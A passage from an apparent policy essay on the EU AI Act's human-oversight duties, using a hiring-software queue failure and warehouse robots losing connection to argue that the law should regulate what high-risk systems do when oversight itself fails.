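Many hiring tools may be exempt from the new duties even after December 2027. If a provider lawfully put a type and model on the market before that date, it can keep selling it without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. The exemption is shorter for systems used by public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

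The European Union partly blamed the delay on a lack of technical standards. These standards are voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they turn legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is generally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

A draft standard on human oversight appeared on 7 August 2026, and DIN, the German standards body, consulted on it until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN's contents list for the draft has relevant headings on reaction time, overload, the transition to a safe state, and cases where it is technically impossible for people to intervene in real time. None of the headings is specifically about the overseer losing connection, although the clauses on reaction time or safe states could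 cover it.

If the draft has a gap there, it may last. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for urgent AI standards. It lets the European standards bodies skip the final vote after a positive consultation and deal with any comments in the next version. If they use this procedure for the oversight standard, the first edition could lack a rule even if an engineer correctly pointed out in September that it was missing.

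### Job applicants and an empty queue

The AI Act also covers systems that cannot physically strike anyone. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment among the fields whose high-risk systems must comply from December 2027.

Suppose a company receives 200 applications a day and uses software to rank them. Each day the software sends 30 borderline rejections to a recruiter, who reverses six on average. If the recruiter does nothing within 24 hours, the rejection goes out. Then the service that fills the recruiter's queue breaks down. The empty queue looks like a quiet week, and the software keeps sending rejections. After ten working days, about 60 people have lost interviews that the recruiter would have given them.

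The designers probably thought of the 24-hour limit as a convenience, but it works as a loss-of-contact rule of "continue", and the failure is silent. A worker hit by a robot knows that something went wrong, but rejected applicants are unlikely to find out because the rejection looks ordinary.

The company might still appear to comply with the AI Act. The software has a review screen, an override and a stop button, all of which worked when the provider assessed it. Providers of hiring software generally do this assessment themselves. The ranking is as accurate as it was before the fault, and the recruiter is trained and has the authority to reverse decisions. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, but an empty queue gives them no such reason.

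A regulator could still argue that oversight is not effective if rejections go out whenever the reviewer fails to respond. That argument is persuasive, but it relies on general wording, while an inspector in the Lyon warehouse could cite a specific sentence. European data protection law may help the applicants more, since it separately restricts significant decisions that software makes without real human involvement.

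Hiring software can easily reach a safe state by holding its decisions until the recruiter is back. It should pause the whole selection rather than only the 30 borderline cases, because if the company went on interviewing the other candidates, it might fill the job before anyone looked at the held applications. A full pause delays the hire but treats the applicants equally.

The mistakes are also easier to correct than a collision. If the company has kept its records and the job is still open, the recruiter can still invite the 60 people. Reviewing decisions afterwards can therefore be real oversight in hiring, if someone notices the failure in time.

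### Should the law require oversight to stay available?

Lawmakers could add a general duty to the AI Act to keep oversight of every high-risk system available while the system runs. Some laws already impose a similar duty for particular equipment. American grid operators must have a monitor that reports when an alarm processor fails, and makers of connected insulin pumps must show that therapy stays safe when the connection fails.

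Manufacturers have good reasons to resist it. The European Union concluded that delayed standards and national authorities had made the AI Act's burden "heavier than expected", and it treated machinery separately partly to avoid overlapping rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the change as a move towards rules for each sector. Manufacturers also don't control the warehouse's Wi-Fi or the customer's internet provider, so they can't guarantee either.

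Needless stops are a problem too. Suppose a warehouse has 200 robots, and each loses its connection for more than half a second ten times a day but for more than ten seconds only once a week. If the robots stop after half a second without a connection, there are 2,000 stops a day, and at a minute each the fleet loses 33 hours of work. If they stop after ten seconds, there are about 29 stops a day, and the fleet loses roughly half an hour. Frequent stops can also reduce safety, because workers who are tired of restarting a machine look for ways to disable whatever keeps stopping it.

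The opposing argument is that if the law requires oversight but doesn't require it to stay available, a company can comply without having oversight that works. The hiring company had everything on the list and still had no oversight for two weeks. A provider that spends money on a dependable review service may also lose customers to one that buys a cheaper service, if both can claim the same compliance. Article 14's flexible wording allows a regulator to demand more, but usually after the harm has happened, and only if the failure is discovered.

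Both sides are right about different versions of the duty. A duty to keep the channel working for, say, 99.9 per cent of the year would be expensive and would still let the software send unreviewed rejections during the remaining hours. It would be better to regulate what the system does when the channel fails. The provider would have to choose and justify a loss-of-contact rule, make the system detect the loss and alert someone, and show by testing that both work. The provider would not have to guarantee anyone's Wi-Fi, and the manufacturer in the example could choose the ten-second wait if the scanners protect workers in the meantime.

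The duty would be easy to meet for the hiring software. The queue could send the recruiter a test case every morning, and the software could hold all rejections until the recruiter had answered it. A company that found this too burdensome would have trouble explaining how it oversaw the software at all. The duty would be harder to meet for a system that cannot safely pause, because its provider would need a real backup.

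The EU could introduce much of this without amending the AI Act. It has told the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and the Commission could use them to explain that effective oversight includes a tested response for when the oversight itself fails. Guidelines do not bind courts, but companies and regulators tend to follow them. The Commission must also write the AI requirements for machinery by August 2028. If it copies the AI Act's general wording, it should state that this does not weaken the rule that an unsupervised robot must stop.
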